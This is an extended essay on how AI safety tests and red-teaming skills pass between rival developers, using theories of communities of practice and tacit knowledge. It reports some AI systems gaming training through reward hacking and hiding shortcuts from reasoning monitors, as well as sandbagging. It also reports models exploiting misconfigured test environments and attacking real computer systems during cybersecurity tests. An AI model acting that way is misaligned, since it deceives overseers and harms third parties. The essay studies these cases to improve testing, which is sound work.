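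Safety testers can easily get different results from the same model. Suppose a model solves a task on one attempt in ten. A team that allows a single attempt will record a success 10 per cent of the time. A team that allows ten independent attempts, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, will record a success about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). A written rule can remove this difference, but it is harder to write a rule for deciding whether a partly correct answer would help someone build a weapon.

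Researchers could check for drift by asking teams at several companies to grade the same set of model answers, then repeating the exercise a year or two later. Teams that regularly work together should agree more closely than teams that don't, especially on answers that call for judgement. If isolated teams agreed just as closely, the prediction would be false.

### Two rival accounts

Rogers, whose stages of adoption the physics surveys borrowed, thought new practices spread through communication. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962 and later editions), he argued that people adopt a practice sooner if it has clear advantages, fits what they already do and is simple, and if they can try it on a small scale and see how it works for others. Rogers distinguished between knowing that a practice exists and knowing how to use it, so he too would expect awareness to spread faster than competence.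 But he would put more faith in good instructions and a simple design.

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, identifies three pressures that make organisations in the same field alike. Governments and other powerful bodies make demands, organisations that are unsure what works copy others that seem successful, and professionals bring shared norms from their training and previous jobs. An organisation that gives in to these pressures looks legitimate, whether or not it performs any better. All three could affect AI developers, since laws may require safety tests, nobody is certain which tests reveal danger, and testers often come from similar backgrounds.

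| Situation | Communities of practice | Rogers | DiMaggio and Powell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes a test | Rivals hear of it but need shared work to run it well | Clear instructions and a simple design close much of the gap | Rivals announce that they use it, however well they run it |
| The test spreads further | Mainly between teams that do similar work | Mainly between similar people who talk often | Mainly from admired companies, or because regulators demand it |
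| A visitor sees only part of the work | She learns little | She can learn if she has instructions and can try the test | The visit helps the company look responsible |
| A tester changes employer | She teaches the test by working with new colleagues | She brings news and persuades people | She brings professional norms |
| Companies have no contact | Their standards drift apart | Each adapts the test to its own needs | Their reports still come to look alike |

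The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict for companies that have no contact with each other. If such companies published similar reports but graded the same answers differently, DiMaggio and Powell would be right about the reports and Wenger about the testing. If they also graded the answers the same way, that would be evidence against Wenger's theory. To separate Wenger's account from Rogers', researchers would need to study a complicated test with excellent instructions and see whether teams still struggled to run it without an experienced colleague.

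The evidence from teaching gives some support to each theory. As Rogers would expect, the physics methods that spread furthest were the ones that fitted into a lecture. Mathematicians' teaching reflected what their departments expected of them, which fits DiMaggio and Powell's theory. But neither of these theories explains the Tennessee experiment as easily as Wenger's does, since weaker teachers there gained mainly from colleagues strong in the skills they lacked.

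### Do rival testers form a community?

Wenger's 1998 book lists 14 signs that a community of practice exists. Cox reprints the list and is surprised that so few researchers have used it. Outsiders can look for only some of the signs among testers at rival developers.

| Wenger's indicator | Can outsiders judge it from public evidence? |
|---|---|
| 1. Lasting relationships, friendly or not | Partly: joint papers and job moves show contact but not how often people talk |
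| 2. Shared ways of doing things together | Partly: reports describe methods but little of the daily work |
| 3. Fast spread of information and new ideas | Partly: publication dates show when each company first reports a method |
| 4. Conversations that need no introduction | No |
| 5. Problems that people can quickly explain to one another | No |
| 6. Agreement about who belongs | No |
| 7. Knowing what others know and can contribute | No |
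| 8. Identities that members define in relation to one another | No |
| 9. Ability to judge whether actions and products are appropriate | No, apart from occasional published criticism |
| 10. Particular tools and documents | Yes: published software and test sets |
| 11. Local stories and inside jokes | No |
| 12. Jargon and shortcuts, old and new | Yes: the terms that recur in different companies' reports |
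| 13. Styles that mark someone as a member | Partly: the format of reports, but not how testers behave |
| 14. A shared way of talking that reflects a view of the world | Yes: published arguments about risk |

The signs that outsiders can judge are mostly tools, terms and arguments, which people in a network of practice may also share without ever meeting. The other signs mostly concern how people talk to and rely on one another, which Wenger learned by taking a desk in the claims office. To check some of these, researchers could interview testers at each company, ask whom they consider part of their field and whom they would call about a particular problem, and compare the answers.

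For now, the safest assumption is that testers at one developer may form a community, while testers at different developers form a network. Testers at different developers could become a community without sharing an office. Wenger-Trayner's *Introduction to communities of practice* gives the example of the Impressionists, who often painted alone but met in cafés and studios to discuss the style they were inventing. A single meeting is not enough, because a community of any size needs some sustained interaction, according to Wenger-Trayner's *Frequently asked questions*. Testers from rival companies could meet regularly, but they could hardly discuss unfinished work as freely as the Impressionists did.

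### How far testers resemble teachers

Safety testers resemble teachers in several ways. Both have written methods that leave much to judgement. A red teamer, like a teacher leading a discussion, has to decide on the spot which answers are worth pursuing. Both adapt methods to local conditions and can remove something essential without noticing. Both also learn a good deal from the colleagues they happen to work with.

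Instructors rarely compete with one another, so the Illinois instructors lost nothing by showing a colleague their worksheets. But a developer that shows a rival how it tests a model may also reveal what the model can do or how it was built. The teaching studies therefore provide little evidence about whether an expert will share what she knows when her employer has reasons to keep it secret.

Instructors can publish everything about a method, so when one fails with a fully described method, the reason is plausibly a lack of skill or support. A tester who fails with a rival's method may instead lack a prompt or a piece of software that the rival kept secret. The gap between awareness and competence is therefore harder to interpret among testers, and a developer could spend months on joint work when releasing one more file would have been enough.

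Teaching methods change slowly, so the instructors in British Columbia had time to refine theirs over two rounds of a course. But AI developers release new models every few months, so a test can become too easy before a rival has learned to run it well. Testers may benefit more from learning how to design and adapt tests than from mastering a particular one.

Failure is also harder for testers to notice than for instructors. An instructor whose discussion goes badly can see that the room is silent, but a tester who fails to elicit a dangerous ability sees a low score, which is the result her employer was hoping for. Comparing testers' skill may be easier than comparing teachers', though, because two teams can run the same test on the same version of a model, while two instructors never teach identical students.

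### Criticisms of the model

*Limits to communities of practice* (Roberts, 2006) reviews management researchers' objections to the model, including its weak treatment of power and trust, and doubts about how large or widely spread a community can be. For rival companies, trust is a bigger problem than size. Testers will not discuss their mistakes if they expect a competitor to use those mistakes against them, however small the group.

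Alessia Contu and Hugh Willmott centred their 2003 criticism on power. According to Cox, they argued that later writers had diluted Lave and Wenger's ideas and adopted the parts that suited managers. They also thought that phrases such as "joint enterprise" made working life sound more harmonious than it is. Wenger replies that his theory is about learning, not politics, though he sees power in every community because some members have more say than others over what counts as good work. He told Farnsworth and colleagues that researchers should combine his theory with others, such as Pierre Bourdieu's work on social class, to explain power in wider society.

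This reply defends the theory but limits its use here. At a developer, managers and lawyers decide whether testers may talk to a rival, and a release date may limit how long they can spend on a test. The theory describes how losing access affects people's learning, but it can't predict when a company will grant access, which depends partly on what each company stands to gain or lose.

Others complain that "community" is too vague. Lave and Wenger never defined a community of practice precisely, and Cox shows that the definition became much looser between 1998, when it meant people tied together by common work, and the 2002 handbook *Cultivating Communities of Practice*, where it meant people who share an interest and learn from one another. Wenger concedes that the concept is in some sense "out of control". He insists that it does not fit every group, since a team shares a task while a community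 of practice learns together about a kind of work, but he also thinks that most groups are partly communities and partly networks. This makes it easy to explain any result afterwards, by calling the testers a community if a test spreads and only a network if it doesn't. Researchers can avoid this by first recording how much the testers work together, and only then checking how well the test has spread.

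Yrjö Engeström, a Finnish learning theorist, thinks apprenticeship suits trades in which masters pass on established knowledge, but not work in which people have to create new knowledge (Lövgren, 2026, *The Primacy of Participation*). His objection matters for safety testers, because even the most experienced have had little time to learn how to test the newest models. Wenger answers that new ideas often arise where different communities meet. That is plausible, but it is a better argument for joint work between teams that both have something to contribute than for sending a master to teach an apprentice.

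Building on suggestions by the education researcher Michael Eraut, Cox lists eight conditions that make communities of practice less likely to form. At least five apply to testers at competing developers: strong competition, time pressure, tight management, separate workplaces and contact mostly through computers. Cox arrived at the list by reasoning and did not measure the effects, so it can't show that such a community is impossible. He also mentions a study of call centres by Marek Korczynski, who found "communities of coping", in which workers supported one another emotionally but did not seem to help one another work out how to do the job. Testers who meet their rivals only at conferences may end up with something similar.

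## Separating what can be written down from what cannot

Before a developer can pass on a test, it has to know which parts a rival could learn from a report or software. Harry Collins, the sociologist who talked to builders of gravitational-wave detectors, studied the same problem elsewhere in physics by following two experiments from the people who first made them work to the people who tried to copy them.

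### A laser that nobody built from the literature

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at ordinary atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got such a laser to work above about half that pressure. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to build one had learned about it. The laser was neither large nor very costly, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

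Several groups tried to build the laser from what they had read, but none of those Collins spoke to succeeded. The laboratories that learned to build one had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. This was partly because scientists deliberately withheld information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that scientists publish enough to prove they have done the work, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". British universities that felt they were competing with one another let visitors in and answered their questions, but volunteered little.

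Laboratories also failed to pass on details because they did not know which ones mattered. One Canadian scientist realised that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. Treating unimportant details as essential also wasted time and money. A laboratory with a working laser supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One British group found such electrodes impossible to make, but another filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that a conversation between the British groups could have saved about six months and £2,000.

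Contact did not guarantee success either. Groups often failed after a visit and had to telephone or visit again. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed. If this holds for safety tests, a manager who has read every report on a test but never run it would make a poor broker.

Collins chose a new experimental field because he expected tacit knowledge to be easy to see there, so his case probably makes tacit knowledge look more important than it is in science generally. He also accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help. Towards the end of his study, a much fuller article appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors to check that the tolerances were right.

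### Sapphire, patience and trust

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a measurement that physicists outside Moscow had failed to match for about 20 years. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. To find it, physicists hang a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it vibrating and time the decay. A team at Moscow State University reported values up to 400 million, while the best result elsewhere was about 50 million. Mistakes tend to lower the result because they let energy leak away through the thread, the clamp or the remaining air. Tests of what an AI model can do have the same bias, since most mistakes make the model look weaker than it is.

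In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and then a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week working in Glasgow. They did not measure a high quality factor on either visit. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 different ways of hanging it without getting above about 20 million. When they asked him for help, he checked his notebooks and said the crystal was not as good as he had told them. They still believed him. Their leader explained that they had watched him work, and when he said a change would make things better or worse, it did. In June 1999, after another week with him and a new crystal, they measured more than 100 million. One of the Glasgow group soon repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

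Some of what the Glasgow group had learned could have been written down in a sentence or two. Checkhov hung the crystal on a very short thread, and he spent half as long pumping out the air for trial runs. The Moscow team had published that a fatty film on the thread, such as pork fat, was important, but nobody could put the right amount into words. An experimenter judged it from the band of grease the thread left on the crystal. The Glasgow group thought patience was the main thing they had learned. They used to accept a value once several runs agreed, whereas Checkhov would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed it.

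Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that people pick up through contact. Experts may keep a trick secret or have no room for it in an article. An expert and a newcomer may pay attention to different things, so that neither thinks to mention the one that matters. People can show some things but not describe them, and they do other things without realising that they are important. Finally, nobody can fully explain some abilities, such as speaking one's native language. A willingness to share therefore solves only part of the problem. But scientists can write down a detail once they understand why it matters, so what can be written down changes over time.

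He also suggests a small addition to written reports: a statement of how hard the work was. Authors could report, for instance, that they needed 165 runs over 17 months to get the first result and now need about seven. Testers could likewise state how many weeks they spent on a model before its score stopped rising. A rival who gave up after two days would then know they had stopped too soon.

Trust mattered because it kept the Glasgow group working through months of failure. It could also keep a group chasing a false result, so its usefulness depends on the judgement behind it. A visit was not always necessary for success, since an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had independently repeated the Russian result using tungsten wire.

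### The parts of an evaluation

Evaluating an AI agent, a model that can use tools and act over many steps, also requires both knowledge that people can write down and knowledge they learn by doing. In one cybersecurity test, for example, a model has to retrieve a hidden string from a computer. The test starts from a threat model, an account of who might use the model to cause harm and how. It ends with someone deciding what the score means, usually after reading transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did.

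| Part | What testers can write down | How a newcomer goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Most of it | Allows the model one attempt when a real attacker could keep trying |
| Task set | All of it | Includes tasks that nobody could solve because a file is missing |
| Software that runs the test | Nearly all of it | Does not notice that a tool has stopped working |
| Elicitation | The final prompts and settings, but little of how the testers found them | Copies settings that suited a different model |
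| Scoring rule | All of it for a hidden string, less for answers that need judgement | Marks borderline answers differently from the inventors |
| Reading of transcripts | A list of problems to look for | Takes a failure as proof that the model lacks the ability |
| Judgement of what the score means | The limit and the reasons for it | Treats a low score as safe without asking how hard anyone tried |

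A developer can hand over the task set and the software as files, and a rival could have them running within days. Elicitation is harder to hand over because testers have to search for what works. They try something, read what the model did, guess why it failed and try again, much as Checkhov did with his thread and clamp. They can publish the prompt they ended up with, but the next model may fail for a different reason.

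### What happened when institutes shared a protocol

Government institutes have tried running the same tests from a common written plan. Their network, founded in 2024 and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union (UK AI Security Institute [UK AISI], 2026). It held joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025. One tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* quotes a lesson from these rounds, that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

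The third exercise, on agents, checked this directly. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two anonymous models on two sets of cybersecurity tasks, Cybench's 40 hard tasks and Intercode's 79 easier ones. The institutes agreed on starting settings, including ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of words a model reads and writes), and then changed one setting at a time.

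| Setting | What the institutes changed | Effect on the share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Added advice on reasoning | No significant effect |
| Tools | Removed Python or the command line | No significant effect |
| Token limit | Doubled it to 5 million | Almost none |
| Temperature (how random the model's choices are) | Tried values from 0.55 to 1.15 | One model did worse at high values, the other hardly changed |

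These results count against the idea that every small choice matters. The institutes had expected larger effects. A rival who got some of these settings slightly wrong would have reached a similar score. But the institutes tested only two models and a few variations, and both models did badly on Cybench whatever the settings. UK AISI warns that more capable models may make better use of a higher token limit.

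For about half of the 79 Intercode tasks, the result depends on how a team counts repeated attempts. One model solved 45 of the tasks on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did the same on 39.

The transcripts also showed things that no list of settings would have. In 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, the models had run into faults in the test computer, such as missing files. These tasks could still be solved another way, but the faults may have lowered the scores. On Cybench, one model used up its whole token limit in about 81 per cent of its failures without getting much closer to an answer, while the other tended to give up long before its limit. A tester who saw only the scores would not know that the second model might do better if it kept going.

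Even the effect of temperature seems to have depended on other settings. The model that temperature hardly affected had two other settings that restricted its choice of words, and Seah and colleagues think these probably protected it. UK AISI's summary of the exercise mixes up the two models and names the wrong one as sensitive to temperature, an error that a rival with only the summary would have no reason to suspect.

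In the other half of the exercise, institutes tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests and sent the other institutes detailed guides for marking the transcripts. Annotators still disagreed about some transcripts. One difficult question was whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Some annotators chose pass or fail even in doubtful cases, while others were quicker to mark a case as impossible to assess. Two language models also marked the transcripts. On average, they disagreed with the human annotators in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and they were usually more lenient.

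The institutes discussed the unclear cases and refined their definitions as they went. They concluded that testers should agree on such cases before they start. This illustrates Wenger's pairing of participation and reification, since annotators found the gaps in the guide by using it and talking about it. The network has since continued both the discussion and the writing. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, reported that members met people from industry in San Diego in December 2025 to compare their methods. The network's written guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), followed the next year.

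### Why the same tasks can give 22 and 41 per cent

An example with invented figures shows how much of a gap between two developers' results a report can explain. Both developers run the same 200 tasks on the same model, which is possible if one gives the other access, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. The model solves 44 tasks (22 per cent) in the first developer's tests and 82 (41 per cent) in the second's. To find out why, the first developer adopts the second's methods one at a time.

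| Method at the first developer | Tasks solved | Score | Would a careful report state the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, 500,000 tokens, standard prompt | 44 | 22% | Starting point |
| Five attempts, any success counts | 62 | 31% | Yes |
| Limit raised to 2 million tokens | 68 | 34% | Yes |
| The second developer's prompt | 82 | 41% | Perhaps the wording, but probably not how the testers found it |

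Suppose a model is tested on 200 tasks. It always solves 30, solves another 35 on 40 per cent of attempts, and never solves the remaining 135. With one attempt at each task, it solves 30 + 0.4 × 35 = 44 on average. With five attempts, the chance of solving a task in the middle group at least once is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent, so the average total rises to about 62 even though the model is no more capable. Which figure is more useful depends on the threat model, because some attackers can try again and others would be detected after one failure.

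Raising the token limit adds six tasks, and changing the prompt adds another 14. How much each change adds depends partly on their order, since a longer run may help more once the prompt is good. In this order, a careful report would account for 12 of the 19 percentage points, and the first developer would get no further than 34 per cent.

If the second developer also published its prompt, the first could reach 41 per cent on this model. But suppose the second developer's testers had written the prompt after reading dozens of transcripts and noticing that the model stopped as soon as its first idea failed. The next model might have a different weakness, such as repeating a command that does not work. The old prompt would then be of little use, and the first developer's testers would need to know how to spot the new problem.

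The published score of 41 per cent is useful in itself, because without it the first developer would have no reason to think 22 per cent was low. A physicist told Collins that nobody would have the patience to build a certain laser without knowing it could work. A rival's higher score encourages testers in the same way, provided they believe it.

### How red teamers learn and work

Red teaming has no fixed list of tasks, so there is less to write down. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, point out that people in the field do not agree on its scope, its structure or how to assess it. Developers still give red teamers written instructions. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, explain that these may describe the model and its safeguards, the risks that matter most and how to record findings.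 Outside experts commonly record each prompt and response, rate the risk and note how they arrived at the rating. Those notes could help a newcomer because they show some of an expert's judgement alongside the case it was applied to.

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work at companies, universities and government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience, and none had more than four years. One team consisted of four part-time interns. Apprenticeship requires an experienced colleague to learn from, and many of these people may not have had one nearby.

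Some interviewees worked from lists. One outside expert received between four and five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of them. A red teamer at a social media company said his team discussed only the keywords it had been given. A rival could quickly adopt such a method, but it would find only the problems the list's writers had already thought of. Automated tools had not replaced human judgement either. Eleven of 15 interviewees had high hopes for them but did not rely on those available, which some described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

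Working closely with others also had a drawback. One interviewee said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults where the training leads them to expect some, and become less creative. A tester who spends months with a rival's team could pick up its blind spots along with its skills. At another company, a manager hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, and a visitor there might have learned to stop too early.

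*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people, mostly academics who study red teaming or publish collections of prompts for it. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so they may not be typical of testers at developers. Ten had reused other people's collections, and they usually adopted the original definitions of harm and rarely questioned them. One exception removed 100 prompts about copyright from a well-known collection because he disagreed with their labels.

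Several interviewees found it hard to decide whether an attack had succeeded. If a model answers a request for bomb-making instructions with steps that would not work, some testers would count the answer as harmful and others would not. One interviewee said only professionals could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Yet none of the 22 interviewees had worked on red teaming with anyone outside computer science, whereas Anthropic worked with biosecurity experts in 2023. A rival that copied the testers' prompts would still need someone who could recognise a dangerous answer.

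Interviews probably miss some of what red teamers know, because people cannot describe a habit they are unaware of. Collins warned in 1974 against asking scientists directly where their tacit knowledge came from. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues agree that watching people work could reveal more of this knowledge. They relied on interviews partly because companies often do red teaming in confidential settings, where outsiders have little chance to watch.

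## Passing on tests through reports, datasets and software

The easiest way for a developer to pass on a safety test is to publish it. Rivals can then use it without asking or taking up the time of the testers who wrote it. Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build the laser from published articles, but testers, unlike laser builders, can download much of what they need.

### Reports on new models

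Developers usually issue a report, often called a system card or model card, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers the company's pre-release tests, including tests for "reward hacking", in which a model takes a shortcut to score well without doing the task as intended. It was Anthropic's first to include a detailed alignment assessment, which looks for signs that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

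Seventeen months later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had a section with the same name. Another section covers whether the model notices that it is being tested and does badly on purpose. A tester at another company can use such headings as a checklist and may find a risk her own team has never looked at. But DiMaggio and Powell would also expect similar headings from companies that want to look responsible, and similar headings do not prove that the tests behind them are similar.

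Readers learn less about how the testers got their results. In Google's report, the general section on elicitation and the section on eliciting cybersecurity skills each take up about one page. The section on eliciting manipulative behaviour is even shorter, although the assessment of that risk is about 11 pages long. One page is enough to describe the main settings, but hardly enough to also cover the attempts that failed.

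Some reports also arrive late. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (April 2025), Kahn and Nolan described how Google published its report weeks after the model, and they quoted a governance expert who called the report "meager". When developers release new models every few months, a delay of several weeks takes away much of the time rivals have to apply what they learn.

### Shared task sets

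A task set is more useful than a description because the recipient can run it. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it had given away red-teaming data that was costly to produce, and that one dataset had been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. Downloading takes little effort, though, so the figure doesn't show how many developers used the data or how well. The researchers whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed rarely questioned the definitions of harm in the datasets they reused.

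A shared benchmark can reveal something about a rival's model that outsiders had missed. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the example of CoTControl, which measures how well a model can control the reasoning it writes while working on a problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model. Developers read this reasoning for signs of trouble, and a model that can control it may be able to keep those signs out. Outsiders did not know about this ability when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist.

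Public tasks become less useful over time, however, because answers posted online can end up in the data used to train later models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game the published alignment benchmarks. A rival that received only the tasks would then need to know how to write new ones. Developers also have good reason not to publish some tasks, such as detailed questions and correct answers about making a pathogen.

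### Open testing software

The UK AI Security Institute released its testing software, Inspect, in 2024. Inspect divides an evaluation into a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that controls the prompts and tools, and a scorer. A tester can therefore run another organisation's evaluation on her own model by changing little more than the model's name. Inspect also logs each prompt, action and answer, so two teams with different scores can look for where their runs diverged. METR now runs its own tests on Inspect.

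Microsoft's PyRIT, also from 2024, is meant for red teaming. It sends prompts to a system, can disguise them by translating or encoding them, scores the replies and uses the scores to choose what to send next. On releasing it, Microsoft said that in one exercise its team had produced several thousand prompts and scored the replies within hours instead of weeks. The company presented PyRIT as an aid to experienced red teamers, not a replacement for them.

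Both programs save a rival months of programming and make it easier to repeat a test exactly. A newcomer cannot learn from either one whether the tasks match a real threat or whether she has tried hard enough to elicit the model's abilities. She is also likely to leave many settings at their defaults, which may suit another model better than hers.

### Published accounts of mistakes

Xerox's technicians learned a lot from one another's stories about faults that had puzzled them. Developers have started to publish similar stories about their own errors. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcut-taking to a model's written reasoning.

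Cheng quotes the details from Google's longer report. The run was small and was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The model left 11.2 per cent of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start and 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of cheating stayed roughly level. This suggests that the penalty was the cause, though the comparison involves only two runs.

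Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, from 100 to 126. The model would have mentioned about 89 of them in its reasoning at the start and 80 at the end. A tester who relied on that reasoning would have thought the model was improving slightly.

After reading this, a tester at another company could find out which graders in her own company's training see the model's reasoning. She could also check solutions for shortcuts and track what share of them the model doesn't mention. She would still have to work out what a shortcut looks like in her own tasks and decide whether a vague remark counts as mentioning it. Checking the graders is worthwhile because Google was not the only company with this problem. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists grading pressure on written reasoning among the mistakes Anthropic disclosed in August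 2026.

Anthropic has also published several accounts of tests that went wrong. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had gained access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access.

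The partner built the environment and Anthropic used it, but they understood it differently, as often happens with a boundary object. A tester elsewhere could guard against this by trying to reach an outside address from every test environment before she starts, whatever the partner has told her. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a program she could copy, which detects when a model tries to escape from a test or unexpectedly gets online, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

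Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. The monitors found various misconfigured test environments that models had taken advantage of, though no system outside the tests was compromised as a result. Testers elsewhere could search their own old transcripts for the same problem, including those where the model completed the task, since it may have earned a good score in a way nobody intended.

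Newcomers can read accounts like these to learn what the company concluded, but a full transcript lets them practise reaching a conclusion themselves. Anthropic released one from the cybersecurity incidents so that others could build on its analysis. Another team could read it, write down where they think the model should have stopped, and compare their answer with Anthropic's assessment. Working through a transcript this way is perhaps the closest that reading comes to sitting beside an experienced tester, although newcomers can't ask questions.

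### What the public version leaves out

Companies choose which examples to publish, and the choice can change what readers conclude. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix of at least seven pages on how the company monitors its own use of its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. But examples Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

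A tester at a rival company who had only the public report would therefore have a long description of the monitoring but would overestimate how well it works. If she copied it, she could also copy weaknesses she couldn't see. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it on a single document. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

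The gap was wider in a later assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private material, agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models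 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A report on a test for dangerous abilities may lose less to redaction than one on research speed, which is an unusually sensitive subject. Redactions made little difference in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where noted, it had seen no other information important to its conclusions that the companies had withheld.

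Cotra thinks secrecy does more damage in a young field. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and she argues that nobody can develop safety standards from judgements that outsiders can't examine. Secrecy also hinders people learning the work, because the withheld examples are often the ones that would show them how an expert reached a verdict. Developers can share some of this material confidentially through the Frontier Model Forum, and outside evaluators sometimes see it, but published documents will continue to leave much of it out.

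### Automated testers

If a program could do the testing by itself, a rival might not need the testers' skill. Petri, which Anthropic built on Inspect and released in October 2025, comes close to doing so. A person writes a "seed instruction", a short description of a situation to explore, such as an employee finding signs of fraud. One AI model, the auditor, then plays the user and simulates any tools the tested model tries to use. If an approach doesn't work, the auditor can go back and try another. A second model, the judge, scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception, and people read the ones that look most worrying.

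The case for such tools is that they hold more of the method than a written guide can. An automated auditor carries out a new search on each new model, while a published prompt is only the result of an earlier search. A company can run the same auditor with the same instructions as often as it likes, but it can't duplicate an experienced tester. The instructions are also easy to share. The appendix to a pilot risk report that Anthropic published in 2025 has entries for its automated auditor's seed instructions, the prompts for the auditor and the judge, and the transcripts.

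Automated testers can also review more material than a human team practically could. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that search flagged. A person reading one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to finish.

The same investigation shows why automated searches still need people to check which records they cover. Anthropic first used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts where Claude might have been online. This search found three incidents but missed another set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident. The wider search later found all four and nothing else as serious, so the automation worked well once it had the right records.

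Developers also have to work out what to test next. Anthropic wanted to know whether its model, Claude Mythos 5, had attacked real systems only because it took them for a simulation. Researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and the model still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. A rival with the same software could repeat this experiment in an afternoon, but would have needed some experience to think of it.

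Judging the results is no easier to hand over. In the institutes' joint exercise, the AI judges gave lenient verdicts, and a team that accepted them without reading any transcripts would have missed failures that people caught. If every developer used the same auditor and judge, they would all tend to miss the same failures.

In *Hivemind*, Sundaresan (2026) proposes a different way for AI to pass on skill. People increasingly explain their decisions and dead ends to an AI assistant while they work, and the assistant stores some of this in its memory. In Sundaresan's system, a colleague's assistant can retrieve it later without interrupting anyone. He calls these records "residues" of tacit knowledge, and accepts that they leave out bodily skill and what a group knows collectively. The system is a prototype for use within one organisation, and he has not measured its benefit. Testers at rival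 companies would also find it hard to share such a memory, since it would contain much more than the test.

### When documents are enough

A developer can reasonably rely on documents and software alone when the test is stable, the scoring is automatic and the receiving team already runs similar tests. A test is stable if its tasks and prompts keep working from one model to the next. Automatic scoring removes the borderline cases that separate teams come to score differently. A team that already runs similar tests may need only a short tip, like the Xerox technicians who used Eureka.

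Nobody has tested this rule directly, but it fits the joint exercise, where the institutes needed far more discussion to mark transcripts by hand than to run the automatically scored cybersecurity tasks.

| Test | Stable? | Automatic scoring? | Who could learn it from documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
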